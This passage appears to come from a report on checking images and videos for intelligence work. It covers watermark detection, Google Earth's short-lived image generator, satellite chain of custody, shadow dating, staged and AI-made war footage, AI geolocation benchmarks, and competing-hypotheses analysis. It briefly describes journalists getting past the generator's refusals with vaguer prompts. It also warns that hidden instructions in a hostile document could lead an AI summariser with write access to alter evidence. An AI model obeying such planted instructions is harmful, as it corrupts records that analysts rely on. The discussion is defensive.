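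Suppose the check wrongly reports a watermark in one untouched image in 10,000. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.27 / 0.0001, or 2,700. Even if only 1 per cent of images are fake, an image with a detected watermark has about a 96 per cent chance of being fake. These figures are invented, but the contrast would remain under most realistic ones.

Asking a chatbot to check for a watermark can also produce a misleading answer. According to *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025), Gemini combines the watermark result with its own reasoning, so an answer of "real" may be the model's judgment of a picture in which the detector found no watermark. When journalists repeatedly asked Gemini about a photograph that the White House had doctored, they got contradictory answers. An agency needs the detector's own result (found, not found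 or unclear), stored separately from any commentary.

### Google Earth, 30–31 July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Google added an image generator, Nano Banana 2, to the web version of Google Earth. Users zoomed in on a real place, clicked "create image" and typed what they wanted to see. The generator started from Google's satellite and aerial imagery of the spot. According to BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?*, the result kept the light, angle and colours of the genuine scene. Google suggested using it to picture ancient Pompeii or a planned house.

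Researchers and journalists immediately tried the tool on other subjects. The open-source researcher Henk van Ess made fake images of a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater beside a hospital in Gaza. He told Brumfiel (2026, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*) that the tool had refused nothing. Brumfiel's organisation, the American broadcaster NPR, made an image of Iran's oil terminal at Kharg Island on fire. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) shows a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one and invites readers to tell them apart. An Axios reporter made an image of an American air base with craters in it (*Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry*, 2026).

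Google said that its tool blocked harmful topics, but *Нарисовали танки в центре Киева за пару секунд* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the BBC's verification team found this only partly true. The tool refused to draw a scaffold for executing traitors beside the British parliament, but accepted a vaguer request that produced much the same picture. It also drew Russian tanks in central Kyiv.

Google's other defence was SynthID. Google said that every generated image carried the watermark and that anyone in doubt could check with Gemini or Google Lens. On 31 July it withdrew the feature while it worked on "stronger guardrails", saying that people were sharing screenshots that appeared to break its rules.

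In the BBC's tests, Google's checks often recognised the fakes, but the journalists got Gemini to call some of them real. That error could have come from the watermark detector or from the model's reasoning. The published evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the Federation of American Scientists' statement that researchers "quickly disprove" the SynthID defence.

Van Ess's result was more damaging: BOOM reports that Google's own verification tool found no SynthID watermark in the images van Ess had made. Google may have failed to mark them, the watermark may have been lost in a screenshot or later edit, or the added objects may have been too small to carry it. Telling these explanations apart would require the original downloads and a record of everything done to them before the test.

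BOOM also reports that a detector from Hive rated one of the fakes 1 per cent for "AI Generated Video" and 0 per cent for "Deepfake". Those labels suggest tests for video and altered faces, so the scores are weak evidence of how well Hive detects synthetic satellite pictures.

The tests therefore refuted Google's assurance that users who were unsure about an image could just ask its tools. They did not show that Google had left its images unmarked, and none of these critics reported a watermark in a picture that AI had not touched. An analyst can still take a positive result seriously, but should never clear an image because the result was negative.

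Even a perfect check would have left most viewers unprotected. Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, credited Google with making the images detectable but pointed out to Fortune (2026) that SynthID is invisible to the naked eye. People check a picture only if they already doubt it, and a picture that looks like Google Earth raises few doubts. *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen* (2026), by anlen and Gregory of WITNESS, makes the related objection that people crop, compress and repost images within minutes, leaving investigators to sort out the results.

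The two concede that other tools could already produce such fakes. Google made it easier, inside a reference that investigators use to check everything else. A Google Earth screenshot alone is now much weaker evidence than it was. But Google told Axios that generated images never appeared in the main version of Google Earth for other users, so an analyst who receives a screenshot can still compare it with the same place and date in the program.

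### From the satellite to the analyst

Professional satellite imagery has a more complete history than almost any photograph online. A customer or the operator orders an image, the satellite records it, a ground station receives the data, and software corrects and maps it before delivery. The chain of custody, the record that accompanies the image, should cover each step. The Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), recommends recording the sensor, the exact time, the location and every correction, and signing the image at capture so that later changes can be detected.

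An analyst can check these details against facts that a forger does not control. Orbital data are public, so the analyst can work out whether the named satellite was in position at the stated time. The analyst can also check whether its sensor could have taken such a picture. On 28 February 2026 the Chinese company MizarVision posted a colour picture of a ship burning at Iran's Konarak naval base. It closely resembled one that the American satellite company Vantor had released that day from WorldView-1, which records only in black and white. In SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, Vantor's Stephen Wood says that MizarVision used AI to colour Vantor's picture, which already showed the ship burning.

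Wood says that an intact chain of custody means "nobody outside the organization could have touched an image", but this doesn't rule out tampering by the organisation itself. The Federation of American Scientists describes buying a picture of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands from a Dutch company and finding that it was doctored. If that company had signed the picture at delivery, the signature would have been valid. A record can be no more reliable than the organisation that keeps it, and governments can put pressure on companies within their reach.

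The best protection is a second image from a supplier who had no part in the first. After militants attacked the airport at Niamey, in Niger, on 29 January 2026, pictures circulated that appeared to show the main civilian terminal on fire (Taipei Times, 2026). Vantor's GeoEye-1 satellite had photographed the airport the same day. Wood's team compared ground features and found that the online image had been altered and showed a different airport.

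A commander who saw a correct "synthetic" label would have known to ignore the online picture, but not whether the terminal had burned. The second image could answer both questions. It can also expose a miscaptioned photograph or a doctored picture with a valid signature, and it works whichever generator the forger used.

The second image has to be recent and sharp enough to show the damage in question. Pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are free, but each pixel covers about ten metres of ground, so they can show a burnt-out district but not a hole in a roof. Clouds can hide a site from ordinary cameras, although radar satellites can image the ground through them.

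### When companies withhold imagery

During the Iran war, second images became scarce. Early in March 2026 Planet, one of the two big American suppliers of satellite images, began delaying new pictures of the Gulf region by four days. On 11 March it extended the delay to fourteen days and added all of Iran, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that on 4 April Planet stopped releasing pictures of the area indefinitely, at the request of the US government. The Jerusalem Post (2026) added that the new rule covered imagery back to 9 March and that Planet expected it to last until the conflict ended.

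Planet gave a serious reason, saying in a statement quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) that adversaries could use its pictures to target allied personnel and civilians. With fresh images of a damaged base, Iran would know which missiles had hit and where to aim the next ones.

The scope of the government's request is less clear. Planet told customers that Washington had asked all satellite companies to withhold images voluntarily. Vantor said the government had not contacted it, but that the company was limiting who could request pictures of areas where American and allied forces were operating, according to The Free Press Journal.

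Whatever the reasons, the restrictions helped forgers. Under the fourteen-day rule, a fake picture of a strike could circulate for two weeks before a journalist could get Planet's picture of the same site from the same day. Under the April rule, the wait had no set end. The research firm FACT rightly argues that this makes false satellite imagery harder to counter. It also recommends more use of human sources, but it sells access to such sources.

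An intelligence agency with its own satellites is better placed to expose a fake than a journalist or a small ally, but it may be unable to publish its evidence. Officials who say that a classified picture disproves a fake are asking for trust, as the State Department did when it announced the Russian video plot in 2022.

If restrictions prevented everyone from obtaining a satellite image, the lack of one contradicting a report is no evidence that the report is true. A tool should therefore record whether an analyst found a suitable second image, looked and found none, was refused access, or never looked. If a company might release images that could settle who attacked whom, a government deciding whether to retaliate has a strong reason to ask for them before relying on any label.

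### The agency's own store of evidence

The chain of custody continues after an agency receives an image. If dozens of people and programs can edit the database that holds the image, the agency may have a good record of how it was handled before it arrived but not afterward.

As a usual safeguard, software calculates a file's hash at collection and stores it with the source, the time and the collector's name. Analysts and AI tools then work on copies linked to the read-only original. Before anyone cites the file in an assessment, the software recalculates the hash, and a mismatch means the file has changed since collection. A match does not prove the file is authentic, because a file that was already fake when collected will also match if nobody has altered it since.

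An intruder who can replace both the file and its stored hash leaves no mismatch, so the agency should keep the log on a separate system with different administrators. Each entry can also include the hash of the entry before it, so that deleting or changing one breaks the sequence. This is the useful part of the blockchain schemes that datos.gob.es describes for satellite data, and one agency does not need a whole blockchain. An intruder could still rebuild the entire log, so the agency should regularly send the latest hash to another organisation.

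The text stored beside an image needs the same protection. An intruder could miscaption a genuine photograph in the agency's files by changing a date or place name. Removing the word "unverified" would be even easier. The hashes should therefore cover captions, source notes and authenticity flags, and each legitimate correction should be a new entry that leaves the old one intact.

AI tools need limited permissions for the same reason. A program that summarises reports needs to read the evidence but not change it. If it can also write to the store, instructions hidden in a hostile document might lead it to alter or delete other records. After a break-in, the agency should compare the store with a copy made beforehand and reopen any assessment that relied on a changed or missing item.

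## Checking an image against the place and time it claims to show

A well-kept evidence store can show that a picture has not changed since an officer collected it, but not that the caption is right. Analysts test the caption with open-source verification, which means checking public images and claims against independent facts such as terrain, shadows, weather and other recordings. A genuine photograph of the burning border post has to match the hills behind the post, the height of the sun at that hour, and any snow or mud on the ground that day, none of which someone lying about the place or date can change.

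Mismatches are usually stronger evidence than matches. If the ridge in a photograph does not exist at the claimed site, the caption is wrong. If the ridge does match, the photograph may be genuine, but it may also show a scene staged at the site or a real view with a fire edited in.

### The steps of a check

The written standard for this work is the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the United Nations human rights office published in 2020. They wrote it for investigators who may need to use online material in court. Under the protocol, investigators preserve material before they verify it, because posts can vanish within hours. They save the file with its hash, its web address, the surrounding page, any metadata and the time of collection.

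The investigator then looks for the earliest copy, usually by running the picture, or a still from a video, through a reverse-image search. *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026) describes a photograph that supposedly showed Hezbollah and Lebanese soldiers capturing an Israeli town during the Iran war. Reuters had published it in May 2023 as a picture of a Hezbollah exercise. An earlier copy like this proves that the image doesn't show the claimed event. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, since search engines miss private channels and much of the public web.

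To establish where an image was taken, the investigator matches fixed features in it to maps and satellite images, and very few features may be enough. In 2018, according to Press Gazette, a BBC team used the shape of a mountain range in the background to locate a massacre of women and children by Cameroonian soldiers. The EBU reports that journalists located the bombed school in Minab partly from two nearby Revolutionary Guard buildings, which they identified by signs in Farsi.

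The location of a video can be enough to show that it was staged. In March 2023, pro-Russian accounts spread a dashcam video in which men speaking Ukrainian and wearing apparently Ukrainian uniforms harassed a woman. Bellingcat, an investigative group that works mainly from public material, reports in *How Online Investigators Proved Video of Ukrainian Soldiers Harassing Woman was Staged* (2023) that the road was deep inside Russian-held territory, where Ukrainian soldiers were very unlikely to be stopping cars.

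Analysts can also compare an image with other recordings of the same subject or event. When a video supposedly showed Iran sinking the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, fact-checkers found that the deck markings differed from those in real photographs of the ship. Many people would have seen such an attack, so the lack of a second video was also suspicious, though a similar lack would mean little for a night raid on a remote border post.

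The investigator also looks at who posted the picture. Tal Hagin, an Israeli open-source analyst whom Tuquero interviewed, has seen accounts change identity to suit the latest crisis. The investigator can use an account's history to decide how carefully to check its pictures, but unreliable people sometimes post genuine photographs.

### Telling the time from a shadow

Suppose the photograph of the border post includes a 10-metre radio mast, whose shadow on level ground is 17.3 metres long. The mast and shadow form two sides of a right-angled triangle:

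tan(sun's height) = 10 / 17.3 = 0.578

The sun was therefore 30 degrees above the horizon. The analyst compares this with where the sun should have been at the claimed place and time:

sin(sun's height) = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos *H*

Here φ is the latitude of the site and δ is the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead that day. *H* is 15 degrees for each hour before or after solar noon, the moment when the sun is highest.

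Suppose the caption places the post at 48 degrees north, at 7 a.m. solar time on the March equinox. On that date δ is zero, so the first term disappears. Seven o'clock is five hours before noon, so *H* is 75 degrees. The right-hand side comes to 0.669 × 0.259 = 0.173, which puts the sun only 10 degrees above the horizon. The mast's shadow should have been about 57 metres long, more than three times the length shown in the photograph, so the caption is wrong about the time, the date or the place.

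If the place and date are right, the sun was 30 degrees high at about 9:13 and again at about 14:47. The shadow points north-west in the morning and north-east in the afternoon, so its direction shows which time is correct. A 10 per cent error in measuring the shadow shifts the estimated time by only about 20 minutes. Forgetting to convert solar time to clock time is a more dangerous mistake, because the two can differ by more than an hour.

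Shadows cannot reveal the year, and they are nearly the same in late March and late September. A photograph taken at the same site and hour a year earlier would pass a shadow check. Weather records can help, since snow or a flooded road may rule out one of the years. Dated satellite images can also help by showing when a building went up or lost its roof.

Analysts have to establish the place first, because calculating the time from the sun requires a latitude. Li, Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *GTPred* that older automatic methods for doing this also needed known coordinates and a visible sky. In practice, the time is often harder to establish than the place. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Information Verification* (2025) describes a verification contest with 50 items, mostly footage of war and violence. Judging by the sample answers, outside sources could confirm the place for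 70 per cent of the material but the time for only 30 per cent.

### The Donbas videos of February 2022

In the week before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian-backed separatists who held part of eastern Ukraine's Donbas region released several videos as evidence of Ukrainian aggression.

On 18 February 2022 the separatist leaders in Donetsk and Luhansk told civilians to leave for Russia. Denis Pushilin, the leader in Donetsk, said on video that Ukraine was about to attack, so the evacuation was starting "today, on February 18". The metadata on both leaders' videos was dated 16 February. The Moscow Times' *Information War Rages Ahead of Feared Russian Invasion* (2022) takes this as the upload date, while Press Gazette takes it as the date of filming. Politicians often record speeches early, but Pushilin presented the evacuation as an urgent response to events when he had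 apparently chosen its date two days before.

The same day, the Donetsk militia posted a video that supposedly showed Polish-speaking saboteurs trying to blow up chlorine tanks at a sewage plant near Horlivka. The militia said it had taken the footage from a dead saboteur. Euromaidan Press' *The busted info ops driving Russia’s false flag pretexts for invading Ukraine* (2022) reports that the file had a creation date of 8 February and had been in a folder created on 4 February. Bellingcat's *Documenting and Debunking Dubious Footage from Ukraine’s Frontlines* (2022) adds that someone had dubbed in explosion sounds, apparently from a YouTube video of Finnish military exercises.

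A forger would have had no reason to insert a date that contradicted the story, even though metadata is easy to edit. A camera's clock can also be wrong, but that would not explain the Finnish explosions.

Two days later a militia in Luhansk released a video of a man who had supposedly lost a leg to Ukrainian shelling. It first showed a man lying on the ground, then a man in hospital. Bellingcat could not establish that they were the same person, but the man on the ground already appeared to have an artificial leg. In a version that circulated later, someone seemed to have blurred the artificial leg. Even so, Russia's Investigative Committee opened a criminal case into attacks in the region and mentioned a civilian wounded in the same village.

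On 22 February, separatist officials said that a roadside bomb on the highway between Donetsk and Horlivka had killed three people in a car, and journalists filmed the burnt bodies. The scene resembled the staged video with corpses that US officials had publicly predicted on 3 February. Bellingcat's *‘Exploiting Cadavers’ and ‘Faked IEDs’* (2022) identified the exact spot and found that the claimed location was accurate, so checking only the location would have supported the false story.

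The vehicles had no number plates and seemed not to have moved after the blast, which was odd but not conclusive. Chris Cobb-Smith, an explosive weapons expert, then examined the damage. The holes in the car were too uniform for bomb fragments and looked like bullet holes, and the panels around them had not buckled. A window in the second vehicle seemed to have blown out towards the supposed bomb.

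The bodies were stronger evidence. One skull had clean cuts on both sides, which Lawrence Owens, an expert on human remains, recognised as part of an autopsy. The colour of the cut edges suggested that the cuts were made before the fire, and the cracks and warping from the heat did not line up across them. Another body had ribs severed in a neat line, as if by surgical shears. An anonymous forensic pathologist also thought that both visible bodies were already dead when they were put in the car.

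These specialists worked from footage and could not examine the car or the remains. But the vehicle damage and the cuts in the bones are separate kinds of evidence, and both suggest the scene was staged. Neither shows who staged it, although it was on a separatist-held road and the separatists used it to accuse Ukraine.

Nobody needed AI to make these videos. Somebody had altered the sound in one and later blurred part of another, but the footage otherwise showed real people, vehicles and corpses. The checks were also too slow to matter much. Bellingcat published its findings about the corpses on 28 February, four days after the invasion began.

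### AI-generated soldiers in real towns

By 2026 Russian sources were using AI to show their soldiers in Ukrainian towns they had not captured. In *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, Bern (2026) of the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group that maps the front line, counted at least 35 suspected cases between June and August. Commercial detection software rated ten of the videos, with high confidence, as altered, and linked such footage to the public video generators Sora, from OpenAI, and Seedance, from ByteDance.

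The towns in the videos were real. People who map the war had long treated a geolocated clip of soldiers raising a flag as evidence that the soldiers had reached that spot. The forgers exploited this habit by including buildings that viewers could find on a map. Geolocation correctly identified the background but could not show whether the soldiers had been there.

Looking closely at how people and objects behaved still exposed fakes. Soldiers had impossible proportions, flags melted into foliage, and shadows were wrong. In one video, supposedly from outside the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz, an oversized soldier with a flag abruptly vanished. In another, from Dobropillya, a flag suddenly seemed to be attached to its pole by the opposite edge. Ruslan Leviev, head of the open-source group Conflict Intelligence Team, said neither compression nor a sensor error could explain the change, according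 to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times investigation.

These visual errors may disappear. Bern reports that they are still widespread, but that the suspected videos increasingly get past detection software. Evidence from outside the video should remain useful for longer. For example, Ukrainian troops were still holding lines inside Dobropillya nearly three weeks after Vladimir Putin announced the city's fall.

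Analysts have to be careful about circular reasoning. If they reject a video because their map shows no Russians in the town, they cannot then use the lack of genuine videos to support the map. A flag that jumps to the other side of its pole is useful evidence partly because it does not depend on the map.

Older checks are still useful too. In August 2026, the Russian channel Voin DV posted clips from villages that Ukraine had just announced it had liberated. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 15, 2026* (2026) judged some of them likely to be AI-made or AI-altered, while others were old footage presented as new. A reverse-image search might catch the old clips.

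Even a real video of soldiers with their flag in a town may not show that they control it. Ukrainian officers say that Russian soldiers sometimes slip into villages in pairs, film themselves with a flag, and are killed soon afterwards. The file, place and date would all be genuine, but the claim of capture would be false.

Such claims can reach decision-makers quickly. On 3 and 4 July, Russian sources posted at least four videos of soldiers waving flags in Kostyantynivka that were suspected or assessed to be AI-altered. A Kremlin aide said Putin stressed the town's capture in a call with President Trump on 4 July. There is no evidence that the videos influenced either president, but anyone checking the claim online that day could have found videos that appeared to confirm it.

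It is unclear who organised the videos. Bern describes a deliberate campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable. Daniel Mealie, who leads ISW's geospatial team, told the Financial Times that individual units were probably making them on their own initiative. Both could be partly right, since the defence ministry reposted several of the videos. Mealie's explanation gained some support in early December, when the analyst Rob Lee said the Russian command had removed a regimental commander in the Dobropillya area. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) reports that the commander had allegedly presented AI-manipulated videos as proof of advances, which would mean the videos were deceiving Russia's own generals.

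Genuine videos also get called fake. RFE/RL's *'Not AI'* reports that when Moscow claimed a town near Kupyansk, a Ukrainian officer posted videos of himself walking there, and Russian accusers called them AI-generated. The officer could answer with a second camera angle, the original files, or a long unbroken shot past damage that also appears in a recent satellite image.

### What AI tools can do in a check

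AI tools are now quite good at suggesting where a photograph was taken. *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee and Trivedi, 2026) reports that vision-language models perform well above the human baseline. The models are still worse than the best people. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on Google Street View scenes, in which a model could turn, zoom and move along the road. Its hardest comparison used 42 rounds from the world championship of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess a location from such scenes. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had an average score equivalent to missing by 207 kilometres, compared with 70 kilometres for the better of the two finalists in each round.

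The comparison is rough. The players had only a minute per round, but they could use a map, and taking the better guess makes them look more accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 also improved to the equivalent of about 110 kilometres when it had to stay in one spot, which is closer to the situation of an analyst with a single picture.

Precision is the main weakness. When asked to name the place, the five strongest models got the country right in 82 to 89 per cent of cases but the street in 27 to 46 per cent. The street figures are very approximate because they come from only 11 questions. An error of a few hundred metres could put a border post in the wrong country and reverse who appears to have attacked whom.

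Performance also varies with the kind of place and picture. Mukherjee and Trivedi found severe bias between developed and developing regions, which is worrying because many wars happen where public street imagery is scarce. They also found that models recovered poorly from a wrong first guess. When Mao and colleagues cropped each view to its top or bottom half, Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98 per cent of its score while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 33 per cent. Social media pictures are often cropped, so an agency should test its chosen model on such pictures.

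The benchmark gives some points for any guess, so its scoring rewards guessing over answering "I do not know". An intelligence agency should prefer "I do not know" to a guess. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 had poor overall scores and often declined to answer, but they were accurate when they did answer, although they may have answered only the easier questions.

AI tools are less useful for dates. Li and colleagues gave 15 models 370 photographs spanning more than 120 years. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.88 out of 1 for the year and 0.85 for the place. Scores this high suggest it could help expose an eleven-year-old photograph presented as new. But the test did not cover the day or hour, which matter most in a dispute over which army fired first.

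Mistakes about place can also lead to mistakes about time. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes a 2025 test in which a model that got the location wrong often got the date and photographer wrong too, because it built on its first error. It is safer for an analyst to confirm the place before asking the tool for the time.

Newer models are not always better at geolocating images. Bellingcat repeated its geolocation test in August 2025, and GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that GPT-5 did considerably worse than an older OpenAI model. When given an image of a beach hotel in the Dutch town of Noordwijk, two versions of GPT-5 placed it in France. Those models are now old, but any update could similarly make the model an agency uses less accurate.

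For now, AI geolocation tools are best used to suggest possible locations. A tool might suggest three towns and list the features that point to each, such as a church tower or a style of road marking. An analyst or a separate program then compares those features with dated maps and images. Until then, analysts should record the tool's answer as "suggested location", because a later reader will take "geolocated" to mean that the features matched.

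### A forger who gets the terrain and sunlight right

An image generator can start from a real view of the site, as Google Earth's briefly did in July 2026, and a forger can calculate the correct shadows with the formula analysts use. The resulting image could pass every test of place and time described above.

This objection is correct about matches. If a forger builds a fake on a real photograph of the border post, the hills will match just as they would in a genuine picture. The likelihood ratio of a match between a genuine picture and this kind of fake is then about 1, so the match should not make an analyst more confident that the post burned. A mismatch is still evidence against the picture, and many forgers are careless enough to leave one.

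The forger also has to match how the place looked on the day the image claims to show. A forger working from Street View or an old satellite image may include a wall that a shell has since knocked down, or leaves on trees that are now bare. Flying a drone over the site could prevent these errors, but the forger still couldn't be sure that the fake would match a satellite image taken the next morning or video that a passing driver had already filmed.

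Other sensors can detect the event itself. In June 2023 the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR recorded an explosion from the area of Ukraine's Kakhovka dam at about the time the dam collapsed. The recording is good evidence of a blast but gives almost no indication of who caused it. Heat-sensing satellites can confirm a large fire, though a single burning post may be too small to detect or may burn out between passes. Military radar may also have tracked the shells.

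Witnesses can describe what happened before and after the picture was taken. It is best to interview them separately, since they may have influenced or coached each other. Physical traces are harder to fake convincingly. Craters can indicate the direction of fire, and metal fragments can indicate the type of weapon. Inspectors need access to the site to examine these traces. A refusal is informative if the accuser controls the ground and has no obvious safety reason to keep inspectors out, as when Moscow rejected a joint inquiry at Mainila.

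These checks also work against staged scenes, which can easily have the right terrain and shadows, but they take time and money. Fiorella, in *Approaching Visual Investigations in the Age of AI Manipulation*, a summary of a November 2025 talk by a Bellingcat researcher, says that the established methods still work but that AI-generated material leads investigators into costly dead ends. Fiorella's rule is that nobody should treat an unverifiable image as evidence. An analyst who cannot verify the picture of the border post should leave it out of the case for either side.

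## Testing the hypothesis of deception

A video of the burning border post can pass every check of place and time without showing who fired. The analyst then has to compare explanations, which most people do badly without help.

A structured analytic technique is a written procedure that makes an analyst's reasoning explicit and open to challenge. American agencies adopted such techniques after a series of surprises in which analysts had held on to a wrong assumption. *A Tradecraft Primer* (CIA, 2009) lists several of these assumptions, including that China would stay out of the Korean War and that Iraq still had weapons programmes in 2003. Jack Davis, a teacher of intelligence analysis, was promoting "alternative analysis" in the 1980s. The term "structured analytic technique" dates only from 2005, according to *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), a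 set of extracts from a textbook by Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The best-known technique is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH, which Heuer (1999) described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Heuer's complaint was that analysts usually pick the answer they suspect is right and look for evidence that fits it. They find plenty, and fail to notice that most of it would fit other answers too. ACH makes them compare all the answers at once:

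1. List every plausible hypothesis, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and assumptions, including anything that ought to be there and is missing.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword, merge or add hypotheses, and take out evidence that does not help to choose between them.
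5. Judge each hypothesis by the evidence against it. The one with the least against it is provisionally the most likely.
6. Find the few items that decide the result, and ask what would change if they were wrong or if someone had planted them.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losers.
8. Name future events that would change the judgment.

The third step differs most from analysts' usual practice because the analyst works along a row, comparing one piece of evidence with every hypothesis, instead of building a case for one hypothesis. This shows which evidence is diagnostic, meaning that it helps to choose between the hypotheses. Heuer's example is a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is.

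A likelihood ratio measures diagnosticity. Heuer's chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, suggests that analysts can replace the marks in the matrix with numbers by estimating how probable each item would be if each hypothesis were true. Dividing one cell by another in the same row gives the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses. If the ratio is 1, the item doesn't help the analyst choose between them, however dramatic it looks.

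Heuer warns analysts to be especially careful not to reject deception just because they have no evidence of it yet, since competent deceivers hide their traces. He distinguishes unproven hypotheses, which have no evidence for them, from disproved ones, which have good evidence against them, and says analysts should reject only the disproved ones. Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, US intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer argues that analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see any indication if India was hiding its preparations.

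### The deception checklists

Four checklists help analysts decide how seriously to take the possibility of deception. They come from a handbook by Pherson, and The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* sets out the questions:

- Motive, opportunity and means: would the suspected deceiver gain, does it have a channel to its target, and could it produce the material? What would exposure cost, and could it tell whether the trick had worked?
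- Past opposition practices: has this party deceived in a similar way before, and have circumstances changed enough to make it start?
- Manipulability of sources: how good is the source's access and record, and could the suspected deceiver control what it reports?
- Evaluation of evidence: can anyone check the critical items from start to finish, do independent sources agree, and is anything missing that should be there?

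Motive and past practice mostly affect how likely deception was before the evidence came in. The questions about sources and evidence help more in judging how much weight to give a particular item. None of the lists produces a probability, and some questions get the same answer in almost every case. Almost any government in a border dispute has a motive to blame its neighbour, a television station to broadcast the accusation and a few artillery pieces, so answering "yes" to every question on the first list may be only weak evidence of deception.

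Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, points out that successful deceptions are memorable, while historians seldom write about the times an army did the obvious thing. An analyst who relies on remembered cases will therefore overestimate how common deception is.

How far a deception would have to reach also matters. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) distinguishes "local" deception, such as an agent inventing a report to earn more money, from "global" deception, in which an adversary coordinates what many sources see. A single report may look the same in both cases, but a coordinated deception should distort many sources in the same direction, while an agent's invented report will probably conflict with the other sources.

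The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) says that analysts too often leave deception to a separate review. It recommends that they consider deception whenever they assess a source or a report, and write down the result so that later readers know about any doubts.

### The border post, worked through

Suppose a government says that its neighbour shelled a border post at dawn. The accuser's state television shows a video of shells hitting the post, and the hills in the background match the real location. There are four hypotheses: the accused state attacked, the accuser staged the attack, a third party such as an insurgent group attacked, and there was no attack. The last covers both an invented incident and an honest mistake.

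Each number below is an invented estimate of how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The simpler marks, C and I, mean "consistent" and "inconsistent".

| Evidence | Accused state attacked | Accuser staged it | Third party attacked | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of shells hitting the post | 0.6 C | 0.8 C | 0.6 C | 0.3 C |
| Detector flags the video as synthetic | 0.2 C | 0.2 C | 0.2 C | 0.4 C |
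| Foreign seismic station records explosions there at dawn | 0.7 C | 0.6 C | 0.7 C | 0.05 I |
| State television has a full report, with a casualty count, nine minutes after the stated time | 0.05 I | 0.4 C | 0.05 I | 0.4 C |
| The accuser has a motive: its army is ready to invade | 0.4 C | 0.8 C | 0.3 C | 0.6 C |

The video is the most striking item but one of the least useful. A government that stages an attack will make sure a camera is running, so the video is slightly more probable if the attack was staged (0.8) than if the accused state really carried it out (0.6), but the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3. The ratio between the accused state and a third party is exactly 1, because a shell looks the same whoever fired it.

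The detector flag does not help distinguish between the first three hypotheses. Suppose the detector flags 20 per cent of genuine videos and 60 per cent of synthetic ones. If there was an attack, the video is probably a real recording, so the chance of a flag is about 20 per cent whoever was responsible. If there was no attack, the video is equally likely to be synthetic or an old recording with a false caption, so the chance of a flag is 40 per cent, the average of the two rates. The flag therefore makes "no attack" somewhat more likely, but the seismic record makes it much less likely.

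Only the television report strongly distinguishes a staged attack from a real one. Journalists rarely have a casualty count nine minutes after a dawn attack on a remote post, unless a crew happened to be there.

An analyst who counts the marks will rank the staged attack first, because it is the only hypothesis with no "I" in its column. The method has this weakness whenever deception is one of the hypotheses. A deceiver arranges the evidence to fit a false story, and an analyst can attribute whatever doesn't fit to the deceiver's mistakes, so a deception hypothesis rarely has many marks against it.

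Using numbers corrects this only if the analyst also allows for base rates. If all four hypotheses start equally likely, multiplying the numbers down each column gives an 88 per cent chance that the accuser staged the attack. But staged attacks are rare, so the next table starts from more realistic, though still invented, base rates for border incidents and shows the probability of each hypothesis after each item of evidence.

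| After | Accused state attacked | Accuser staged it | Third party attacked | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 70 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Video | 75 | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| Detector flag | 69 | 4 | 12 | 15 |
| Seismic record | 81 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Television report | 59 | 23 | 10 | 7 |
| Motive | 48 | 37 | 6 | 9 |

On the same evidence, the accused state's responsibility is now slightly more likely than staging. Staging has gone from a remote possibility to a serious one, which would be a good reason to delay retaliation but no reason to announce that the accuser staged the incident.

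Heuer's sixth step shows what to check next. Without the television report, the chance of staging falls from 37 to 8 per cent, so the analyst should find out when the report actually aired and whether a crew was already at the post. Software can remove a row and recalculate in a moment, but people find it harder to set evidence aside. Heuer (1981) describes an experiment in which researchers gave people made-up scores for telling real suicide notes from fictitious ones. The participants went on believing the scores after the researchers admitted inventing them.

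Two of the calculation's assumptions could easily be wrong. Multiplying down a column treats the items as independent within each hypothesis, but the video and the television report came from the same government, so they may partly repeat each other. The calculation also assumes that the base rate doesn't already include motive. If the analyst has raised the base rate because an army is massed on the border, the last row counts motive twice and should be removed.

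### Does the method improve judgment?

Heuer's chapter says that ACH increases the odds of getting the right answer. Researchers took a long time to test this, and the results are mostly discouraging.

Two papers report the main experiment with working analysts, so they don't independently confirm each other. Fifty intelligence analysts took part, some of whom had just learned ACH and were told to use it. They judged which of four groups a person belonged to from stated base rates and a list of characteristics, which let the researchers calculate the correct probabilities.

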